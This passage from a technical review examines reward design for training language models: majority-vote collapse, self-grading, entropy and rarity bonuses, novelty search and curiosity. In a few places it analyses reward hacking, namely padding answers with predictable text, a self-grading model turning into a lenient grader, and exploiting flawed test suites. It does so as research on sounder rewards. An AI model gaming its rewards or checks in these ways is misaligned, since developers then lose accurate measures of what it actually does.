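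| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy per token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The product reward favours short answers because every extra token multiplies it by a probability below 1. If each token has probability 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens gets about 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but the model can then raise its average by padding the answer with text that is easy to predict, such as repeated text.

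Accuracy rose and then fell under nearly every tested setting of the sampling temperature, update batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem. A longer run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Tuning can delay the failure considerably, but a setting that nobody tried might be stable. Results for self-certainty already differ between teams. It was one of the two slowest rewards to decline in these experiments, but Rahman and colleagues saw it collapse in every setting they tested.

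How long a model can train on majority voting before the rewards fail also depends on the starting model. He et al. trained seven models this way under deliberately harsh settings and counted the steps until fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards agreed with the true ones. The counts ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The test needs no labels, and it used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training runs it was meant to predict.

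### Why more problems make collapse likelier

He et al. trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems were stable, but from 512 problems upwards, the self-assigned reward unexpectedly rose while true accuracy fell. This collapse occurred in all three repetitions at 512 problems and in none of the three at 32.

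One proposed explanation is that a model trained on few problems overfits to them and changes little elsewhere. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't show why larger sets should lead to one common answer.

Ding proposes a mechanism. Some parameters affect every problem in the same direction, for example by making one number more likely as the final answer whatever the question. Ding's model gives each of N two-answer problems the logit

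zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to problem i alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. Suppose half the problems favour + and half favour −, equally strongly. Their pushes on v cancel.

If chance moves v slightly towards +, the problems that favour + become more certain and those that favour − become less certain. As the table of drifts shows, a problem pushes harder as it becomes more certain, until its preferred answer reaches a probability of 0.79. The two sides therefore no longer cancel, so v moves further towards + and the imbalance grows.

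This growth stops once the individual problems are certain enough, so the outcome depends on a race. Let a be the size of each problem's own logit and w = λv the shared shift. With step size η,

da/dt = (η/N) F(a) and dw/dt = η λ² F′(a) w.

Each problem sharpens at a rate proportional to 1/N, because it appears in only a fraction of the batches. The shared shift receives a contribution from every batch, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

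d(log w)/da = λ² N F′(a)/F(a).

Integrating from the initial a to the point where the drift peaks, F\* ≈ 0.096, shows that w grows by a factor of exp(Λ), with Λ = λ² N log[F\*/F(a)]. If random sampling starts the shift at size δ, the shift becomes large enough to flip answers when N exceeds about

N_c ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² log[F\*/F(a)]).

For λ = 0.1 and problems that start at 62 per cent certainty (a = 0.5), the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51. The tipping point in Ding's simulations was Λ ≈ 2.6, which gives a critical number of about 510 problems. The simulated value was 536. Above that number, accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent while the self-assigned reward rose to 0.999. The critical number is close to He and colleagues' threshold, but this is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 and nobody has measured λ in a language model.

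Models that start out more confident can train on more problems without collapsing. In simulation, increasing the initial certainty from 54 to 75 per cent raised the threshold from 189 problems to 8,740. If every problem starts above 79 per cent, the shared shift shrinks from the start and the model doesn't collapse, however many problems it trains on. This may be why Shafayat and colleagues' easiest problems were safer. Ding also calculates how large a bonus for varied answers would stop the shared shift from growing, a remedy closely related to rewards for rarity.

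Ding then tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The network read six digits and decided whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. One version subtracted the output for the swapped halves from the original output, so any parameter change that affected all inputs equally cancelled out. This removed the shared direction, and none of 168 runs collapsed. When Ding put back a shared direction at least as strong as the effect of a training step on its own problem, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. These results show that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

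The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would fail. Ding measured the couplings in each initial network and simulated its training. The simulations picked the more common outcome in 71 per cent of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent. They ranked the runs by risk fairly well, however. One ordinary network started so confident that the theory predicted essentially no growth, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The couplings change during training, which explains some of the errors but not that one. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

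### When wrong votes still help

Training a model on its own wrong majority answers can still improve its accuracy on other problems. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and usually had a clear lead. Over 100 steps of training, none of the majority votes matched the correct answers, but the model's accuracy on two held-out competitions improved. If training only moved the model towards its majority answer on each problem, it should have made the model worse.

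In another test, they trained the model on one problem at a time, using six problems where the highest-reward answer was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. The model had also come to answer both correctly when trained on them directly, so they were unusually good candidates for improvement. Training on errors can therefore help on other problems, but this test doesn't establish how often it does.

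Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong vote does little damage unless the errors on different problems push in the same direction. They estimate that a problem's own update accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it, because each training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to shared parameters. With 256 problems, unrelated errors of equal size add up to about 16 times one error, while a component common to all of them adds up to 256 times its size in one error.

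In five models, the updates computed from majority votes and from correct answers on the same responses pointed in indistinguishable directions. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After correction for sampling noise, the estimates lay between 0.997 and 1.013. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The update from voting still raised the expected true reward on 82 per cent of them, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong labels.

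The most informative test corrupted the correct labels in two ways. Reversing a random 20 per cent of the rewards left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones gained it, reduced the cosine to 0.29. At 31 per cent, the rule turned the update slightly away from the right direction. The rule-based errors did far more harm because they favoured short answers on every problem.

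Rahman and colleagues also found that many wrong labels can be harmless. They replaced the correct answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong answer, then kept those labels fixed. Qwen models still improved at maths and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on the model and the subject. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models can benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

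Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of label. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a held-out set. After 20 steps of training on voted labels, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. On the full set of 500 problems, single-attempt accuracy rose by 24 points with voting and by 26 with correct answers. Accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with voting, but to 84.5 per cent with correct answers. Most of the gain from voting therefore came from making the model's usual answer more consistent, while training on correct answers did much more to improve the answer itself.

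These findings are compatible with Ding's account. Wilson and colleagues' main comparison ended after 20 steps, long before the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' run. Ding's shared shift starts at the size of random noise and grows, so early measurements could easily miss it. Wilson and colleagues also found that, over nine successive steps, the errors from voting built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Nine steps are too few to tell whether that small common component would grow into a collapse or stay harmless.

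The two teams disagree more directly about stored labels. Wilson and colleagues report that labels from the frozen base model were nearly as accurate as live votes but produced much less of the update that correct labels would produce. Shafayat and colleagues found that stored labels worked about as well as live votes over a full run. The model may therefore learn more per step from live votes early on, but train less stably later.

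### External checks and self-grading

A checking program avoids the feedback because it scores an answer without regard to how often the model gives it. This works best when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. give the example of integration, where finding a formula can be difficult but a computer can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. Proof checkers such as Lean can verify a proof in seconds. Ordinary text can also provide a reward if the model has to predict how a passage continues.

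He and colleagues argue that such rewards stay reliable as models improve. That is true of a sound proof checker, but if a set of tests passes some wrong programs, a more capable model has more opportunities to exploit this flaw.

Self-grading is meant to use the difference between checking and solving, with the model rather than an external program doing the checking. But a model can also get a higher reward by becoming a more lenient grader. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of its problems, passes 90 per cent of its correct solutions and passes 10 per cent of its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.34. If it learned to solve 60 per cent, the reward would rise to 0.58. If it instead passed every solution, the reward would rise to 1 without any improvement in the solutions.

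Separating the model's grade from the reward removes this incentive. If a program sets the reward and the grade is only recorded, a higher grade doesn't increase the reward. Using a frozen copy of the model as the grader also keeps the grading standard fixed, although the policy can still learn to write answers that the copy wrongly accepts.

He et al. tested self-grading on the arithmetic game Countdown. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, with each model judging whether its own expressions were correct. They class this reward as external because the arithmetic is easy to check, but the loop is closed in the sense used here because the model still grades its own answers.

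Both models reached higher accuracy with self-grading than with a confidence reward based on trajectory-level entropy. At around step 200, the self-assigned rewards began to agree less often with the true ones, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit its own grading. Agreement then recovered and settled above 0.5, a low threshold for a yes-or-no verdict, while the true reward kept rising. The self-grading run did not collapse, even though it used far more problems than the 512 at which majority voting had failed. But the tasks were different, and they did not report majority voting on Countdown.

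The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two wordings of the grading request, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent. Countdown is a favourable case because checking an answer takes only a few sums. A model that can't reliably recognise a correct proof or a good essay would learn much less from its own grades.

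## Rewards that favour outputs the model currently finds rare

Majority-vote rewards and rarity rewards both change with the policy, but majority-vote rewards drive a model towards one answer, while rarity rewards drive it towards several. The difference comes from the curvature of the objective behind each reward.

### Slope and curvature

Let F(π) be any smooth objective. To raise F, training should reward each output by the slope of F at the current policy,

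r(y) = ∂F/∂π(y),

which is the gain in F per unit of probability added to y. The table gives this reward for a model that produces A nine times in ten and B once.

| Objective | Reward for y | A (90%) | B (10%) | Where training leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward, both outputs worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No pull either way |
| Half the chance that two samples agree, ½ Σ π(y)² | π(y) | 0.90 | 0.10 | One output |
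| Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y) | −log π(y), up to a constant | 0.11 | 2.30 | An even split |
| Sum of logarithms, Σ log π(y) | 1/π(y) | 1.1 | 10 | An even split |

All four objectives stay fixed throughout training, but only expected reward gives each output a fixed reward, because it is the only one that is linear and so has the same slope everywhere.

Suppose a training step moves a little probability from output A to output B. If the objective is strictly concave, B's reward falls relative to A's, which weakens the incentive to move more probability to B. If it is strictly convex, B's reward rises relative to A's, which strengthens that incentive. A strictly convex objective can't peak at a mixture of outputs, because from any mixture it rises in at least one direction. Training therefore ends with all the probability on one output, and the starting point determines which one.

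A strictly concave objective has a single peak, but that peak can be at a corner, where the model always produces the same output. For example, suppose output A has reward 1 and output B has reward 0, and we subtract ¼ Σ π(y)² from the expected reward. When the model always produces A, the slope is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the penalty is too weak to raise B's probability. Adding entropy or the sum of the log-probabilities instead rules out corners, because the slopes of these terms grow without limit as an output's probability approaches zero.

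Some rewards, such as the payoffs of a rock-paper-scissors player facing a copy of itself, aren't the slope of any objective, so we can't classify them by an objective's curvature.

### Tasks with many steps

For an agent that takes many actions, such as a robot exploring a building, the relevant distribution is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines concave-utility reinforcement learning as maximising a concave function of this distribution. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) proves that an objective with bonuses for varied actions and varied states is concave in this distribution if neither bonus has a negative weight.

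*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) shows that the entropy of the visited states is not concave in the policy itself, because averaging two policies' choices at each step doesn't average the states they reach. Suppose one policy always turns left and another always turns right. Over two turns, choosing one policy at the start produces only left-left or right-right, whereas choosing again at each turn can also produce left-right and right-left.

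Their algorithm therefore keeps a mixture of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how often the mixture visits each state.
2. Set the reward for each state to the slope of the objective at that distribution.
3. Train a new policy to maximise this reward, which stays fixed for the round.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight η and scale the older weights by 1 − η.

To use the mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout.

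Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, the objective is entropy, η = 0.1, and the mixture starts with only A. B is rarer, so each new policy always produces B, and A's share falls to 90 per cent, then 81, and reaches 48 after seven rounds. A is now rarer, so the next policy always produces A. From then on, A's share alternates between about 47 and 53 per cent.

Hazan and colleagues prove that each round closes a fraction η of the remaining gap to the best possible value, apart from errors that grow with η and with inaccuracy in the estimates and training. For entropy, they add a small constant σ inside the logarithm, because otherwise a state the agent never visits would earn an infinite reward. With σ = 0.001, such a state earns about 6.9.

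Zahavy and colleagues describe a game between a learner and a player that sets the rewards. The game covers the same case and many others, including imitation of an expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the linear case, in which the second player sets the same reward every round. Zahavy and colleagues explain why a developer can't simply find the final reward and freeze it. At maximum entropy over two outputs, both earn the same reward, so a learner trained on that frozen reward could switch entirely to A without losing any reward.

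### Entropy bonuses

The usual way to reward rarity is to add τ H(π) to the expected reward, where τ sets the strength of the bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum when training also includes a KL penalty of strength β:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/(β+τ)) · exp(r(y)/(β+τ)).

The bonus flattens the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gives one correct answer fifteen times as often as another and β equals τ, the odds between them at the optimum are the square root of fifteen, or about 3.9 to 1. The bonus flattens the probabilities of bad outputs too, so an output that the reference model produces once in 100 million times enters the formula with a weight of one in 10,000.

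Without a KL penalty, the number of bad outputs matters even more. Suppose two correct outputs earn 1 and a million wrong ones earn 0. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy is correct only 4 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.05, it is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, but if the rewards of two good outputs differed by 0.1, it would produce the better one 7.4 times as often as the other. A language model can write far more than a million wrong outputs, so τ has to be much smaller, and the policy again all but stops producing good outputs whose rewards are only slightly lower.

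*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that entropy bonuses and KL penalties prevent mode collapse because every output still has some probability at the optimum. But that probability can be too small to matter, as the odds under a weak KL penalty showed.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In the softmax model, the logits then change at the rate

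dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ R, where R = Σ rₖ.

The probabilities stop changing when pᵢ = rᵢ/R, so the model produces each outcome in proportion to its reward. Two poems with rewards of 0.71 and 0.73 end up with 49 and 51 per cent of the probability, whereas maximising expected reward would reduce the first poem's probability to zero.

The paper presents the average scaled reward as the objective. But that average is Σ pᵢ (rᵢ/pᵢ) = R for every policy that gives each outcome some probability, so there is nothing to maximise. Training still changes the model because the gradient calculation treats the probability in the denominator as a constant. The objective that training actually climbs is

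F(p) = Σ rᵢ log pᵢ.

The slope of F with respect to pᵢ is rᵢ/pᵢ, which is the scaled reward, and its gradient with respect to the logits is rᵢ − pᵢR. When no reward is negative and R is positive, F is concave and stays the same throughout training. Maximising it is then equivalent to imitating a dataset in which each outcome appears in proportion to its reward. The paper's convergence proof relies on −F/R.

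Because each output's probability is proportional to its reward, small rewards for bad outputs add up. If one good output has a reward of 1 and a thousand bad ones have rewards of 0.01 each, the good output gets only 9 per cent of the probability. Adding the same amount to every reward also changes the target distribution, though it doesn't change which policy maximises expected reward. The method is therefore better suited to checking programs that give wrong answers exactly zero than to reward models.

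In practice, the algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples. Suppose a group has eight correct answers, seven of them A and one B. Plain GRPO gives all eight a weight of zero because their rewards are equal. IPS-GRPO divides each reward by the answer's frequency, which gives 1.14 for each A and 8 for B. GRPO's normalisation then turns these into weights of −0.38 and 2.65. Very small groups can't restore balance this way. If a group has only two samples and they differ, each has a frequency of one half, so both rewards are scaled equally.

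The first test used a grid with several equally good regions, where an agent's reward depended on where it stopped. Error was measured as the distance between the distribution of the agent's stopping points and a target distribution proportional to reward. In two dimensions, scaling reduced the error from 0.028 with GRPO to 0.003. In four dimensions, it reduced the error only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Both methods also used an entropy bonus.

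In the smaller grid experiment, where 35 paths led to A and 7 to B, the agent trained with scaling kept reaching both end points with similar frequency, but it still settled on a few paths to each. The method preserves variety only between outcomes that the developer has defined as different.

The largest gains were on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each trained version of Gemma-3 4B found. FlowRL is another method meant to match output probabilities to rewards.

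| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal graphs consistent with given data | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D structures consistent with a view from above | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules consistent with observations | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was variety that GRPO would have destroyed and how much was new variety. Also, 43.9 is the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and a cap on the scaling. The others ranged from 17.6 to 42.2, and the lowest came from groups of four.

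The molecule experiments are weaker evidence for scaling itself. On one drug-design task, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different molecules scoring above 0.80, and REINVENT, a standard method in the field, found 5,695. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418. On a harder task that restricted the allowed reactions, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found one. But IPS-GRPO replaced REINVENT's whole learning rule, and the comparison didn't include plain GRPO. If each molecule counts as its own outcome and a batch has few repeats, nearly all the molecules have the same estimated frequency. Scaling then multiplies their rewards by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor.

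### A fixed reward that spreads probability

GX-Chen and colleagues obtain a varied optimum without making the reward depend on the current policy. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation, first sets a threshold for a good output. Outputs below the threshold keep their original rewards. A good output y instead receives

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)],

where z, the anchor, is a good output that the reference model produces often. When this reward goes into the formula for the penalised optimum, π₀(y) cancels, and every good output gets the same weight, π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β).

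The change to the reward can be tiny. In the earlier example, the reference model gave correct answer A 30 per cent of the time and correct answer B 2 per cent of the time. At β = 0.001, the method raises B's reward from 1 to about 1.0027, which moves the optimum from 94 per cent A and 6 per cent B to an even split.

In the theory, this reward stays fixed because it depends only on the original reward, the reference model and constants. The algorithm changes it slightly by choosing a new anchor from each batch. This shifts the rewards of all good outputs by the same amount, which changes their lead over bad outputs but not the balance among them. The threshold can also be a percentile of the batch, in which case an output that counts as good early in training may fall below it later, as the rest of the batch improves. Variety doesn't depend on these changes, since the proof holds with a constant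 anchor and threshold.

A fixed reward can therefore have a varied optimum, provided that another part of the objective supplies the curvature. Here it comes from the KL penalty, which charges output y a cost of β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Subtracting that cost from the augmented reward leaves

r(z) + β log π₀(z) − β log π(y).

The first two terms are the same for every good output, and the last rewards rarity, so the method works like an entropy bonus that applies only to good outputs. At β = 0.001, this bonus is weak, so random sampling can keep the policy away from the optimum for a long time.

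When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to say 1 or 2, many runs with the augmented reward ended close to an even split, whereas almost every run without it settled on one number. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended chat requests and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after training with GRPO. With the augmented reward, it was 4.14 under the usual KL penalty and 4.62 under the reversed one, KL(π₀‖π). The standard errors were about 0.25, so the gain under the usual penalty could be noise. The proof of an even spread doesn't cover the reversed penalty. On two molecule tasks, the method found 4 to 12 per cent more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT.

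### How strong the pull towards variety must be

The objective is harder to classify when the reward comes from the model's agreement with itself, because a bonus for variety then adds a concave term to a convex one. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate which term wins. In their simplest model, a problem has n possible answers, and an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it. A second term of strength c pulls the policy towards giving all n answers equally often. Together they form the objective

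F(p) = ½ Σ pᵢ² + (c/n) Σ log pᵢ.

The second term is the objective of inverse probability scaling with the same reward for every answer, right or wrong.

The curvature of F in the direction of answer i is 1 − c/(n pᵢ²). At an even split, where pᵢ = 1/n, this equals 1 − cn. It is negative only if c is greater than 1/n, so when c is less than 1/n, any small imbalance grows.

There may also be resting points where one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The slope for an answer is pᵢ + c/(n pᵢ), and it must be the same for the leading answer and its rivals. Solving that condition gives

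c = n M(1 − M)/(n − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at M = ½, where it equals n/(4(n − 1)). If c is greater than this value, no lopsided resting point exists and every starting policy moves to an even split.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.278. The table assumes training starts with one leading answer and nine equally likely alternatives.

| Strength c | Stable policies | Starting share above which the leader takes over |
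| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Leader at 95% | Any lead |
| 0.20 | Leader at 76%, or every answer at 10% | 24% |
| 0.25 | Leader at 66%, or every answer at 10% | 34% |
| 0.30 | Every answer at 10% | Never |

Preventing a collapse therefore takes a weaker pull than reversing one. A developer who adds the term early can use a value of c that would not help a model that had already collapsed.

Hwang and Hwang tested the upper boundary on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered each ten-option question with a single letter. They started with a collapsed model and slowly increased c. Estimating agreement from 16 samples lowers the predicted boundary to c = 0.243. In all four runs, the model's answers spread out again at that value or by the next measurement. Because the same parameters produce the answers to all the questions, and those answers mostly collapsed onto the same letter, each run counts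 as one test rather than one per question.

The boundaries depend on the reward. For majority voting with ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.363 and 0.766 before any GRPO normalisation. The KL penalty of 0.001 in TTRL is far below both, but the comparison is rough because that penalty pulls towards a reference model rather than an even split. Raising the sampling temperature changes only the speed of the collapse in this model.

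### Adding a bonus before or after GRPO's division

Developers more often use a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang study one equal to −c log f, where f is an answer's share of the samples in its group. How strong the bonus must be depends on whether the developer adds it before or after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

If seven samples in a group of eight give the leading answer and one gives another, the majority-vote reward is higher by 1 for the leading answer. The bonus is higher for the rarer answer by c log 7, or about 1.95c, so the rarer answer has the higher total if c is above 0.514. For a group of G samples in which one differs from the rest, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1). If the developer adds the bonus before the division, the division rescales the total without changing which answer is ahead.

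If the developer divides first, the majority reward grows but the bonus stays the same size. The standard deviation of seven ones and a zero is about 0.33, so the division raises the leading answer's advantage from 1 to 3.02. The bonus then needs a c of at least 1.554 if the model has nearly collapsed. If the model still gives varied answers, 1.375 is enough, about 2.7 times the strength needed before the division.

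They tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with majority voting on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95 per cent of the samples that had an answer. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66 to 79 per cent of the eligible problems had collapsed. When the bonus was applied before the division with c = 0.6, at most 2 per cent collapsed in any of the six runs, compared with 62 to 77 per cent when the same bonus was applied after the division. In further runs, the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, in line with the predictions.

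The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but gave up most of the improvement on single attempts.

| Measure on the 128 problems | Untrained | Voting alone | Voting with bonus before division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt (pass@1) | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one correct in 32 (pass@32) | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

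The last row shows that a developer who could use a separate model to choose among 32 answers would have done better with the untrained model than with either trained one. For this use, the bonus only reduced the damage from voting.

### Why rarity alone can't correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang prove that a reward which treats all answers alike can't change their order by probability. Treating answers alike means that if two answers swapped probabilities, their updates would swap too. Majority voting, entropy bonuses and bonuses for rare answers all treat answers alike in this sense.

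Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40 per cent and the correct one at 30. To overtake, the correct answer would first have to become equally probable. But two answers with equal probabilities receive equal updates, so they stay equal. They must also have been equal at every earlier moment, because in a smooth system of this kind only one path leads to any given point. Answers that start with different probabilities therefore never become equal. A strong bonus can bring the two probabilities arbitrarily close, but the wrong answer always stays slightly ahead.

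The proof covers exact average updates to a single problem with its own logits. Random sampling or parameters shared between problems can reverse the order of two answers with similar probabilities. In the ten-option test, some collapsed questions switched to a different letter, but such switches don't systematically favour the correct answer. The proof doesn't apply to inverse probability scaling with a checking program, because the program gives correct and wrong answers different rewards. If the correct answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0, scaling removes the wrong answer even when it starts as the majority.

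## Rewards for being different from the past

Training under a rarity reward can settle on a stable mix of outputs. For example, inverse probability scaling gave two poems with rewards of 0.71 and 0.73 nearly equal shares of the output. A novelty reward instead compares each output with a record of past ones. The record keeps growing, so the reward for an output falls each time the model repeats it.

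By contrast, a common novelty bonus makes the model try the same two poems but doesn't keep both in its output. The bonus is 1/√N, where N counts how often the output has appeared, including this time. Suppose the model always writes the poem with the higher total of quality and bonus. It alternates at first. But the worse poem needs a bonus at least 0.02 larger than the better poem's, and its bonus would fall to 0.02 by its 2,500th appearance, so it never appears that often. It makes up 12 per cent of the first 8,400 poems, but only about 0.2 per cent of the first million.

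### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe a method that rewards nothing except novelty. It is an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, copies the best-scoring ones with random changes, and repeats. The developer first chooses a behaviour description, such as the place where a robot ends up. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run every candidate and record its behaviour.
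2. Score each candidate x by its average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and a stored archive: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest.
3. Add behaviours that score above a threshold to the archive.
4. Let the highest-scoring candidates reproduce.

If earlier robots stopped at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a corridor and k is 2, a robot that stops at 2.5 scores 0.5 and one that stops at 9 scores 6.5. Once the archive contains the robot at 9, a second robot that stops there scores 3. If the second robot enters the archive too, a third scores 0.

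Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in mazes, using small evolving neural networks as controllers. The conventional score, or fitness, increased as the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal decreased. The harder maze had dead ends near the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. The novelty score used only the robot's final position and no information about the goal. A third version selected robots at random.

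| Selection by | Easier maze: runs solved | Harder maze: runs solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for search guided by the conventional score. On the harder maze, search guided by the conventional score did no better than chance.

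This is strong evidence against one fixed score, but not against fixed scores in general. A score based on distance along the corridors would not lead robots into the dead ends, because that distance falls steadily on the way to the goal, but a developer has to know the route to calculate it. Novelty search also relied on a fixed test of success, which was whether a robot had reached the goal. A robot at the goal scored no higher for novelty than one in any equally unvisited corner.

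The method's success depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Search using the conventional score solved it in 2, and the difference was not significant.

The results also depended on how the search described a robot's behaviour. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path instead of one did little harm. Rounding final positions to a grid also did little harm, except with the coarsest grids. But when the description was the robot's distance from the goal, the search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different places can be equally far from the goal, so a robot that had found a useful new route could get the same description as one in a dead end.

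Novelty search solved the harder maze in all 40 runs even when its archive kept only the latest 250 entries, so it didn't need a permanent record there. A limited archive lets old behaviours become novel again, which could make the search repeat itself, but any such repetition didn't stop it from solving the maze.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty alone gives a developer no reason to keep a good output. Bailey raises this objection to novelty search, arguing that an agent may abandon behaviour that helps it survive in favour of something newer. Quality-diversity methods address this by making outputs compete only with others of the same kind.

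The best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The developer chooses a fixed performance score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The features define a grid, with one cell for each combination of height and weight. After filling some cells with random designs, the algorithm repeatedly picks a stored design, makes an altered copy, and measures the copy's speed and features. It puts the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a slower design. Otherwise it discards the copy.

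MAP-Elites sorts designs into a grid by traits such as weight and keeps the best one in each cell, so a slow, heavy robot can survive even if every light robot is faster. A design that would enter the grid early on could be rejected later, with the same score, because a better one occupies its cell. If all scores are positive, every accepted design raises the sum of the scores in the grid. That sum is a fixed objective, and maximizing it requires a good design in every cell that can be filled.

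Mouret and Clune suggest that the variety also helps performance, because a design from one cell can be a good starting point for another. They cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better designs for each cell than separate searches did. However, the method preserves only the kinds of variety that the developer chose. If two equally fast robots have the same height and weight but walk differently, it keeps only one. It also produces a collection of designs, whereas language-model training usually produces a single policy. D'Aliberti and colleagues used a similar method against mode collapse, storing one correct example per solution, with each solution as a cell.

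### Curiosity and the noisy television

A curiosity reward uses the agent's own predictions instead of a list of past behaviours. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is its prediction error. Familiar places become predictable and no longer give a reward, so the agent moves on. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) dates this idea to 1990 in its history section.

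Prediction error fails as a reward when part of the world is random, which is called the noisy-TV problem. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. A new room may give a higher reward at first, but that reward falls towards zero as the agent learns the layout. Eventually the screen gives more reward than any room the agent has explored.

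In 2017, Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid such distractions by predicting only features of the scene related to the agent's actions. Burda and colleagues tested the remaining weakness in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training. In another 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues had the agent predict the output of a frozen, randomly initialised network applied to what it was seeing, instead of predicting future events. The network's output is never random, so an event is no longer rewarding merely because the agent could not foresee it, though unfamiliar images still are.

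Schmidhuber's own remedy, from 1991, was to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. The later version measures improvement as compression. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to encode the history h using predictor p. When learning changes the predictor from p to p′, the reward is

r = C(p, h) − C(p′, h).

A thousand fair coin flips take about 1,000 bits to encode both before and after learning, so they give no reward. A thousand alternating zeros and ones also take 1,000 bits if the predictor treats them as coin flips, but almost none after it finds the pattern. Finding the pattern therefore gives a one-time reward of nearly 1,000 bits.

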